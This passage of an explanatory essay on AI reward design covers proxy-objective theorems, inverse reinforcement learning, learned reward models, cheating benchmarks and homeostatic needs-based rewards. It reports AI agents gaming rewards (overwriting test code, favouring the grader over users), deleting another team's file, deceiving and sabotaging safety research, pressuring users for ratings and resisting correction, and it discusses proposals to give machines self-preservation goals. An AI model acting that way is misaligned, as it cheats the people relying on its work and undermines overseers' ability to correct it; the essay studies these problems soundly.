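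Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that a machine could become curious and creative if its goal was to discover new regularities in what it observed. Soares replies that the machine could better achieve this goal by producing encrypted data and then revealing the key to itself, since each revelation would count as a discovery. Discovering regularities goes together with creativity in humans, but the goal leaves out most of what people value about art and science.

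Soares assumes the thesis about complexity and fragility rather than defending it, but he explains why an omission can do so much harm. When an objective leaves out something people care about, the best solution often pushes that thing to an extreme, because nothing in the objective limits it.

### What happens to the goods left off the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this idea into a theorem. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and is better off when any of them increases. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy objective that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and it increases the proxy's value as far as it can.

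The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. The proof is short. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a better score, so the world would not yet have settled.

One example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of these four values. Because attention and space are limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy for utility includes only revenue and engagement.

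Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total utility of 16. The system raises revenue and engagement equally and, once it runs out of spare resources, takes equally from the other two. Utility increases at first and reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5, but the proxy can still go up. When the proxy peaks, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, diversity and well-being are at 0, and total utility is 14.1, lower than at the start. Someone who saw only the early results would have concluded that the proxy was good.

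The main theorem shows when the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below any chosen level. Under some technical assumptions, this holds, for example, when each further gain in an attribute brings less benefit relative to the resources it uses, and that benefit eventually approaches zero. The theorem also requires that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall low enough. Under these conditions, fully optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below the chosen level, whatever method the robot uses.

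These assumptions suggest two ways to avoid the loss. The first is for the robot to hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, so that a suitable proxy rises only when the person's utility rises. This is hard in practice, because the robot would have to protect things nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this produces steady improvement if the proxy always contains the attributes that matter most at the moment, the robot changes the world slowly enough, and it doesn't waste resources. The robot must also let the person make the changes.

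The theorem is therefore a strong argument against writing one incomplete reward and leaving a powerful machine to maximise it. It doesn't show that written rewards fail when people can revise them. It doesn't favour evolved needs either, because rewards based on a robot's battery charge and motor temperature leave out almost everything the family cares about.

### How much a safe reward has to specify

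Marklund and colleagues approach the same problem by counting bits. In their model, the designer provides information about human preferences, and a very capable agent maximises a reward based on it. They prove that a safe reward needs at least $d/p$ bits, where

$$d = v\log_2\frac{v}{w} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-w}$$

Here $v$ is the performance required for safety, and $w$ is roughly the performance of an agent that maximises an arbitrary reward. The number $p$ is the chance that the agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried, averaged over the possible environments. When $p$ is small, the designer has to identify many good outcomes so that at least one is possible.

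If $v$ is 0.5, $w$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need far more. Describing a single outcome for a programming agent might take terabytes, and a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

That estimate depends heavily on the basic theorem's assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences aren't like that, since a person who dislikes broken glass in the kitchen will also dislike it in the hall. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and they argue that the minimum would probably still be very large. Nobody knows how closely either version matches human values.

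Their results also depend on the agent's competence. An untrained humanoid robot would fall over and stay there, whatever its reward function. They prove that even a reward with very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it only weakly. Designers can weaken the optimisation by stopping training early or keeping the policy close to one they already trust, but both methods also limit what the agent can achieve.

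### Games that people turned into scores

There is also evidence that people can write rewards for quite elaborate goals. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), online participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and invented single-player games with scoring rules. They described the games in ordinary language and could play and revise them. The researchers excluded games that broke the rules, duplicated others or were too unclear or complex, and kept the remaining 98.

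They then translated each game by hand into a short program. Every program had one part for how to play and another for how to score, and some also had instructions for setting up the room or ending the game. A separate program, which worked much like a reward machine, could run this code on a record of someone's play and calculate the score. The game programs can also constrain how the player reaches the goal. In one participant's game, for example, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

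The games shared many building blocks. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all uses, although half of the 126 structures appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues used the programs to build a model that generates new games. The model learned to score human-likeness by comparing the real programs with randomly corrupted versions, and the researchers then used an evolutionary search to look for varied programs with high scores.

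A separate group of 100 people rated the participants' games and the generated ones on seven qualities, including how fun, creative and human-like they were. Ratings didn't differ significantly between the participants' games and generated games of the same general types. Generated games of new types were rated harder to understand and less fun to play than the participants' games, and about 1.4 points less human-like on a five-point scale.

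This is good evidence that short programs can represent many goals that ordinary people invent. It is weaker evidence that they can represent values, because the researchers asked for games with scores and excluded those that needed too much subjective judgement. The simulator also made measurement unusually easy. A program could check directly whether the player was holding a ball, whereas a kitchen robot's program would have to work this out from camera images. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to write a program for a goal such as "I want to do well in school".

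### Bounded and open-ended tasks

Some tasks, such as winning at chess or writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check step by step, have tests that are very close to the concept. The agent must also be unable to change the test, unlike the programming agent that rewrites its own tests. It helps, too, if the agent can't affect much else. A chess program controls only its moves, so however hard it tries to win, the other things people value don't change, or in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the attributes missing from its reward remain constant.

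Keeping a house in order has none of these advantages. No sensor measures whether a home feels comfortable, the robot can influence the people who judge its work, and nearly everything it does affects something else. Premise 1 is therefore false if it means that people can't write rewards for *any* human task, but much more plausible if it means that nobody can write a complete reward for an open-ended task once and safely let a very capable machine maximise it. Many tasks lie in between, and designers can sometimes narrow a task to make its reward easier to write. For example, a robot that only loads the dishwasher needs a much simpler reward than one that runs the household.

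The gap between a concept and its measurement remains when selection replaces the designer. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a search that copies and varies the best designs, to develop a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The circuit used tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Under the proposal to evolve needs, people would no longer write the robot's reward but would still choose the measure of fitness, and selection could exploit loopholes in that measure in the same way.

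## Learned rewards: taking human values from data

A designer who can't write a reward for honesty can use a learned reward, which a program fits to human choices, ratings or text. This is the main alternative to evolving a reward, and developers already train language models this way. Anyone who argues for evolving needs-based rewards therefore has to show that learned rewards also fail and that evolved ones would do better.

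### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. For the kitchen robot, the procedure might go as follows:

1. Record what Anna does in the kitchen, and in which situations.
2. Assume some rule that connects her reward to her actions, for example that she usually does what is best by her own standards.
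3. Search for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable under this rule.
4. Train the robot on that reward function.

Learning a reward function has advantages over having the robot copy Anna. A reward function is usually much shorter than a full description of her behaviour, it can still apply in a different kitchen, and it lets the robot do the job better than she does.

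According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018), step 2 has changed over time. The first methods looked for the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later ones assume "noisy rationality": people choose an action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so better actions are more likely but mistakes still happen. Suppose Anna washes the wine glasses by hand on eight evenings and puts them in the dishwasher on two. The odds are 4 to 1, so the inferred value of washing by hand is ln 4, or about 1.39, higher than that of using the dishwasher.

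This works badly when mistakes aren't random. If Ben means to be asleep by eleven but is still on his phone at midnight nine nights out of ten, the learned reward for using the phone exceeds the reward for sleeping by ln 9, or about 2.2. A robot trained on that reward might help him stay up on his phone.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

One might hope that a program could learn Ben's reward and his weaknesses together. Mindermann and Armstrong show that observation alone can't achieve this. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy $\pi = p(R)$. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. Even if the program knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, many different pairs fit:

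| Planner | Reward | What this would mean if Anna washes up every evening |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R$ | She likes a clean kitchen and knows how to get one. |
| Anti-rational | $-R$ | She hates a clean kitchen and always does what is worst by her own standards. |
| Indifferent | 0 | She wants nothing and washes up anyway. |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | At each moment, she wants to do exactly what she is doing. |

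The first two rows make the same predictions in every kitchen, so no further observation can distinguish them. But a robot that adopted $-R$ and pursued it competently would keep the kitchen filthy.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but don't prove, that the realistic pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, so preferring the simplest explanation would probably not select it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a pair. The anti-rational pair is about as simple as the rational one, since it differs only by two minus signs. The last two rows are close to the simplest possible, because a short program can build them from the policy itself. But a realistic account of Anna has to describe her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number can change how much people will pay for goods, and the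 effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

A program therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how people make mistakes that it can't learn from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they constantly judge each other's mistakes and often agree. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but it is too strong because it leaves out systematic bias. A much weaker assumption would rule out the second row, namely that Anna is more often right than wrong about how to get what she wants.

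The result is a serious problem for inferring values from behaviour alone, but it doesn't rule out learned rewards. The hard cases are those where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. For example, Ben's sister may think his late nights are a weakness, while Ben says he enjoys them.

Mindermann and Armstrong also mention the idea of treating human biases as rational in the environment where humans evolved, which might appeal to supporters of evolved needs. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also require assuming that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

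### Which part of a person to learn from

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) thinks that a program needs to learn more than people's preferences between options. In one psychological test, children can point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and they know they will get the tray they *don't* point to. Three-year-olds often point to the five treats anyway. A program that took their choices at face value would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

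Preferences also give little guidance when the world changes. American law traditionally gave landowners control of the space above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A list of people's earlier preferences about land couldn't have settled whether planes should be allowed to fly over it, because the list wouldn't have included their reasons for wanting to own land.

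Sotala tentatively proposes that human values are concepts. When many similar situations have led to reward, the brain forms a concept that covers them and attaches a good feeling to it, and the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. A child whose friends have often cheered her up might come to value friendship itself.

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), Patrick Butlin considers a different target, the reward function of the human brain. He sees some reason to think that powerful AI aligned with it would help people lead good lives, but he finds this considerably uncertain because many questions about human psychology are still open.

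The choice of target could matter to Ben, who loves sugar but wants to stay healthy. A robot that served his brain's reward function might bake every day, while one that served his concepts might hide the biscuits. The choice also matters for the proposal to evolve needs, since needs such as hunger belong to the reward function. If Sotala is right, human values depend both on those rewards and on the life in which a person learned from them, so giving a robot something like hunger would be only a small part of giving it human values.

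### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each one a score. Developers of language models therefore collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that assigns a number to any answer. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

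Suppose the kitchen robot has broken a glass and could report it in three ways. Out of 100 people, 75 prefer report A to report B, so $r(A) - r(B) = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. Out of another 100 people, 60 prefer B to C, so $r(B) - r(C) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Only differences in reward matter, so we can set B's reward to 0, which makes A's reward 1.10 and C's −0.41. The formula then predicts that about 82% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared the two. A neural network can also estimate rewards for reports that no one has seen. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

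The formula applies noisy rationality to pairs of answers, so it makes the normative assumption that answers people choose more often are better. If raters tend to prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, the reward model will reward confidence.

Next, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. They usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so that the quantity to maximise for an answer $y$ is, on average,

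$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the new probability, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy makes $\pi(y)$ proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

This penalty can keep a mistake in the reward model from having much effect. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 5 points to one nonsensical answer and 0 to everything else, and the original model produces that answer once in a million times. With $\beta$ at 1, training makes the nonsense about 148 times as likely, but it is still only about 1 in 6,700 answers. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the penalty is weaker and the optimisation stronger, and the same mistake makes nonsense 99.8% of the answers.

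### Rewards in ordinary language

Language models now do much of the grading. In one common design, the grader receives a constitution, a list of principles such as "choose the more honest answer". It compares pairs of answers according to these principles, and its choices replace those of human raters. In another design, the grader follows a rubric, a checklist for a particular task, and the reward is the total number of points it gives. A rubric for the broken glass example might give 3 points for admitting that the glass broke, 2 for not blaming the cat and 1 for offering to sweep up.

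These methods weaken premise 1 considerably. Ordinary code has none of a babysitter's background knowledge, but a language model has learned a lot of it from text. The designer can therefore use the word "honest" and rely on a language-model grader to supply much of its meaning. But the grader can judge only the evidence it receives, so it might well give full marks for honesty to a robot that hid the pieces under the fridge.

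Learned graders also have quirks that nobody intended. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality. It scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the chatbot learned to mention them. OpenAI used some of the resulting text to train further models, and several versions mentioned goblins excessively. In an older example with a human judge, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it instead, which fooled the person watching.

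### Whether models already have the concepts

Many researchers who work on language models think the old worries about machines following instructions too literally are out of date. If you ask a chatbot for help making paperclips, it gives sensible advice and doesn't propose turning the planet into paperclip factories. These researchers think training on human text has already given the models the concepts that designers couldn't write down.

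Tests by the evaluation group METR support part of this view. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code. The models showed that they knew users wouldn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked, so a model can evidently have a human concept without acting on it. In a METR comparison that Rogero reproduces, models cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, in 70% with "Please do not reward hack" added, and in 95% with an instruction to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

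Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, accepts that the language models of the time were mostly nice, but he thinks this depends on how they learned. A language model first learns to predict text written by people. When the next letter in the text is "a", training makes the model more likely to output "a", which turns an observation of human behaviour directly into behaviour of its own. Human habits and desires come along with it. Byrnes illustrates how much this stage contributes with invented numbers for the chance that a model produces a correct difficult proof:

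- $10^{-50}$ before any training
- 0.1% after learning to predict text
- 1% after training on human or AI feedback
- 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Imitation multiplies the chance by $10^{47}$ in this example, and everything afterwards multiplies it by only 300.

Byrnes expects future AI to work more like a brain, with reinforcement learning building its behaviour from scratch. Such an agent could watch someone queue for ice cream and learn that queues lead to ice cream, but it would not want to queue unless it already wanted ice cream. Similarly, it could learn everything about human kindness without becoming kind. Humans often copy people they admire, but Byrnes attributes this to built-in social drives.

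Byrnes also considers whether designers could train a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and use it as the reward for such an agent. He thinks this would fail because feedback training of language models relies on weak optimisation, like the larger $\beta$ above. An imagined opponent objects that too much optimisation just makes a language model print "bean bean bean". Byrnes answers that this is harmless only because the model got its abilities from imitation, and strong optimisation damages them, whereas an agent that got its abilities from reinforcement learning would become more capable under stronger optimisation and could intelligently exploit the classifier's mistakes.

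The argument is a convincing reason not to assume that every future machine will have a chatbot's good manners. It is less conclusive about systems trained first by imitation and then with a lot of reinforcement learning, as today's leading models are. Byrnes expects these systems to become less nice as the amount of reinforcement learning grows, but he isn't sure how far better training could prevent this.

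Byrnes's argument is an even bigger problem for evolved needs. Robots that learned entirely from needs such as battery charge would never have imitated people, and he attributes the niceness of current models to imitation alone.

### Rewards from a user's heart rate and exam results

David Silver and Richard Sutton propose a different use of human data in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They expect powerful agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on "grounded" signals, meaning quantities measured in the world, such as profit, exam results, energy consumption and hunger. A neural network would choose and combine these signals to suit each user. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps for a user who asks to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

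The user would also say how satisfied they are, and this feedback would adjust the combination of signals. A small amount of human judgement could then guide a large amount of learning. Silver said in a podcast that such a system might avoid the paperclip problem, because it would change its reward as soon as the paperclips began to distress people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained.

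Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a capable agent could exploit any of these signals. It could raise the step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise all day. User feedback doesn't solve this, because the agent could pressure the user into giving good ratings. Byrnes is unsure exactly how Silver and Sutton's two levels are meant to fit together, but he argues that even a clever way of choosing between combinations of signals can't help if every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour.

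Designers can correct an agent that attaches trackers to paint shakers, and Byrnes agrees that such correction works today and will keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about changing proxies also assumed that the robot lets people make the changes. Silver and Sutton offer a way to revise the reward, but they give no reason to expect a very capable agent to allow it.

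Byrnes mostly challenges others to write down a reward function and promises to find the loophole, which doesn't prove that every combination of signals is dangerous. He has no solution of his own, although he thinks one probably exists. He discusses one option, rewarding only short-term results such as fitness over the next hour. This might remove the incentive to take control of the user's life, but it would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

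### What cheating rates reveal about training

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares how often leading AI agents cheat. The test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

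OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the best models mean little. The difference between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance.

Even the lowest rate may be too high. Gray Swan points out, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents get such opportunities many times a day. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

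The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five models whose results it analysed. Its cybersecurity tests required the models to find hidden strings while following set rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats these rates as minimums because the automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more. AISI takes this as a sign that training techniques matter a great deal.

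A cheating rate is not a reliable measure of how bad the training reward was, because these tests measure behaviour on new tasks, and the same behaviour can have several causes. The training process may have rewarded cheating, or the reward may have been accurate while the model learned the wrong lesson from it, as the CoinRun agents did. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, even found specification gaming in models that had received no training on the tasks. Some cases, perhaps including the deleted file, could simply be misjudgement. Low rates can also mislead, because an easy test can make a model look more honest than it is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that models with rates near zero on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

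Controlled experiments give better evidence about the effect of the reward. *Steering RL Training* describes a small language model, Qwen3-4B, that was rewarded for solving programming problems but could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. It learned to do this within about 100 training steps in every run, and then cheated 79% of the time in evaluation. The researchers compared it with a version trained without the loophole, which makes the reward a much more likely cause than anything the model had learned from text. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two related DeepSeek models and finds more cheating in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had received more reinforcement learning. Its rate of 13.9% was the highest of the 13 models tested.

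Both results concern training with automatic checks, which resemble written rewards more than learned ones. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero summarises, is more relevant to learned graders. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model conflicting information about what users wanted and what the grader would score highly. As training progressed, o3 increasingly chose what the grader would score highly. One would expect this if training teaches a model to get high scores from its grader, however well the grader's instructions are written.

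The reward still doesn't fully determine what a model learns. Rogero also describes inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. In Anthropic's experiments, models that learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Inoculation prompting reduced these other behaviors, even though the same exploits could still earn reward.

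The recent low scores are consistent with Byrnes's view. In a comment on his reply to Silver and Sutton, he predicted that companies would soon use existing methods to correct the dishonesty of models like o3. He was mainly worried about agents in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part. The scores do show that developers can greatly reduce cheating on at least some tests without first evolving rewards.

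### Selection with a learned grader

A designer could also combine the two approaches by using a learned grader to measure fitness. A language model would score how well each robot treated the family in its simulated kitchen. This would bring human concepts into the process, but thousands of generations of selection could strongly favor whatever the grader scores highly, much like a low $\beta$, and robots that only looked considerate to the grader would score as well as robots that were considerate.

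Selection would also add a step between the designer and the robot's behaviour, because the designer would no longer choose the robot's drives directly. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes that choosing them directly is probably safer, even though nobody yet knows which drives to choose. The robot can still learn the wrong goal from whatever drives selection produces.

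## Needs: rewards that keep a body or machine within limits

Hunger makes a fox hunt, and the fox stops once it is no longer hungry. This matters to people who worry about powerful machines. A robot rewarded for each plate it cleans can always earn more by cleaning another, but a robot rewarded for meeting its need for energy seems to have nothing more to gain once it is charged.

### What counts as a need

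Each need has an internal variable $h$ that the agent must keep within limits, such as the kitchen robot's battery charge. The need is fully met when $h$ equals the setpoint $h^*$. The battery might have limits of 5% and 100% and a setpoint of 80%. An agent with several needs must keep all of their variables within limits at once. Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, calls the region where all the variables are within limits the viability zone.

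*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) criticizes earlier "homeostatic" programs for keeping arbitrary values within a set range when the program's own functioning was never at risk. Labelling such a value "hunger" doesn't make it a need. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) calls a body "vulnerable" if its condition affects its ability to look after itself. A robot would be vulnerable in this sense if a low battery slowed its wheels and made the charger harder to reach.

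A task, by contrast, is something a person wants done, and the robot can fail at it without being harmed. For example, a robot that fails to wash the plates can still function.

Having needs is also different from having survival as an explicit goal. A fox that eats because it is hungry may have no idea of death. If it finds poisoned bait when hungry, it will eat it, which satisfies its hunger but kills it.

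Finally, an agent may keep itself running only as an instrumental goal, meaning that it does so because this helps it achieve something else. A robot rewarded only for washing plates may learn to recharge because it can't wash them with a flat battery. If its owners switched permanently to paper plates, it would no longer have a reason to recharge, but a robot with a need for energy would keep recharging.

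### Reward as a fall in drive

In the 1940s and 1950s, many psychologists thought animals learn whatever reduces an inner drive such as hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward function. They define the drive as the distance between the animal's internal state and its setpoints:

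$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ control how quickly the drive grows. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose a fox has an energy level of 4 and a setpoint of 10, and each meal adds 3. With $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint.

| Meal | Energy | Drive | Reward |
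|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 → 7 | 36 → 9 | 27 |
| Second | 7 → 10 | 9 → 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10 → 13 | 0 → 9 | −9 |

The reward from the same meal is largest for a hungry fox, smaller for one that has just eaten, and negative for one that is full, so no one has to write a separate rule against overeating.

A reward for *reducing* the drive might seem to encourage the fox to starve itself so that it can enjoy the recovery. Discounting prevents this. If we write out the discounted return and collect the terms for each drive, most of them cancel:

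$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the only way to increase the return is to make the later drives smaller. Maximising reward therefore means staying as close to the setpoint as possible, with more weight on the near future.

As a check, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the fox eats two meals, then stays at 10. Its return is 27 + 0.9 × 9 = 35.1, which equals 36 − 0.1 × 9. If it waits one step before eating, the return falls to about 31.6.

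When $\gamma$ is 1, the second term disappears and the total depends only on the starting and final drives. A fox that let its energy fall to 1 before eating back up to 10 would get a total of 36, the same as one that ate immediately. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable.

### Acting early, and misjudging food

The model also explains why animals act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal because they were already compensating for the expected drop. Simulated agents trained on the homeostatic reward learned the same response.

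But the reward works only if the agent judges its needs correctly. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate what food will do for them from its taste and smell. This would explain why they like saccharin, which has no calories, and why food that goes straight into a vein isn't rewarding.

One way to model very tasty food is to add a bonus $T$ to the reward for each meal. With squared distance, this has the same effect as raising the setpoint by $T/2K$, where $K$ is the size of the meal. If the fox's meals carry a bonus of 18, the setpoint effectively moves from 10 to 13, and the third meal earns 9 instead of −9. The fox now overeats, although its body has not changed. A robot with a faulty battery gauge could similarly overcharge.

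### A reward from the chance of survival

Yoshida starts from survival itself. At each step the agent has some probability of still being alive at the next one, which depends on its current state. The reward is the logarithm of this probability:

$$r_t = \log P(\text{alive at } t+1 \mid s_t)$$

The chance of surviving many steps in a row is the product of the chances for each step. Logarithms turn products into sums, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can add up these rewards.

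When the future is uncertain, the expected sum gives only a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability. Suppose one path leads to a state with a 40% chance of survival, and another leads with equal probability to a state with a 90% chance or one with a 10% chance. The uncertain path gives a 50% chance of survival overall, but its average reward is about −1.20, compared with −0.92 for the certain path. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore choose the certain path, where it is more likely to die.

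Yoshida tested the reward in a three-by-three grid containing food and poison. The agent's battery held up to 100 units and lost one per step, and food restored five. At battery level $E$, the chance of surviving a step was $e^{-(E-60)^2/1000}$, and eating poison halved it. Agents that acted at random typically survived for less than 25 steps. Trained agents lived much longer, kept the battery near 60 and typically ate no poison, although nobody had labeled the objects for them.

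The logarithm of that survival formula is $-(E-60)^2/1000$, so apart from the poison, the reward is a penalty for squared distance from a setpoint of 60. Keramati and Gutkin reward a fall in the drive, while Yoshida in effect penalises its level at every step. The equation for the discounted return shows that both rewards lead to the same best behaviour if the drive is the same. Starting from survival has the advantage of giving the drive a meaning, because distance from the setpoint now measures danger. In the experiment, however, the danger was invented, and a full battery was as deadly as one at 20, with about a 20% chance of surviving the next step.

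### Machines with something at stake

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that researchers treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. They think an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have its own goal of self-preservation. Drawing on soft robotics, they propose machines that regulate their own condition as living bodies do. They hope this would make the machines care about what they do and work better across a range of environments.

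Man and colleagues later tested a simple version of the idea in a program that recognised handwritten digits. The digits affected the program's learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example. "Taking in" a digit from 5 to 9 raised the rate, and taking in a digit from 0 to 4 lowered it. Every so often, the program used its reading of the current digit to predict how taking it in would change the rate. It tested the predicted rate on recent examples and took in the digit only if its accuracy improved. Misreading a digit could therefore damage the program's ability to learn.

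The researchers also repeatedly swapped the labels of randomly chosen digits, so that what the program had learned became wrong. When the labels stayed the same, an ordinary program with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary program fell almost to the level of guessing, while the vulnerable one kept improving.

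This is weaker evidence for vulnerability than it appears, because the successful program could test changes to its learning rate on recent data, which would probably help any program when labels keep changing. The comparison programs had learning rates that were either fixed or drifted at random. A fairer comparison would be a program that ran the same tests but could set its learning rate freely, without having to read digits correctly.

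### The case for several bounded needs

*Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) focuses more on safety than on adaptability. It argues that machines become dangerous when they increase one quantity without limit. Living things don't usually do this, because too much food or heat harms them just as too little does. A machine with bounded objectives would bring its variables close to their setpoints and then stop.

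Having several objectives is meant to add further protection. One simple reward for them is

$$-\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - s_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the current value of objective $i$, $s_i$ is its setpoint and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose two objectives have equal weights of 1 and each is 4 units from its setpoint, for a total penalty of 32. Perfecting one while the other slips to 8 units away would double the penalty to 64. With a penalty proportional to plain distance, both situations would score the same, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the lopsided one.

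Pihlakas also expects such a machine to accept correction more easily. If its designers build it to expect that setpoints may change, it has little reason to make long-term plans around the current ones. Pihlakas suggests including some objectives that aren't strictly needs, such as "be agreeable" and "avoid harming the human operators".

### Benchmarks for knowing when to stop

A safe reward helps only if agents can learn from it. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tests this in a set of small grid worlds. In one, the agent only collects food. In others, it loses points when it has eaten too little or too much, or has to balance food with drink. Standard learning algorithms trained for about a million steps in each world before being tested on new layouts. The language model GPT-4o mini learned only from the record of its earlier moves.

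The average scores below include DQN, a standard algorithm that did best of those trained on these three worlds.

| Agent | Unlimited food | Food within limits | Food and drink within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

DQN and the language model were excellent at finding food, but in the second world, where they also had to know when to stop, they did no better than random moves. That failure probably wasn't due to a general lack of skill, and the hand-written rules show the problem was solvable. Other algorithms struggled even with unlimited food, so their low scores are weaker evidence about needs. The language model had only one trial per world because of the cost.

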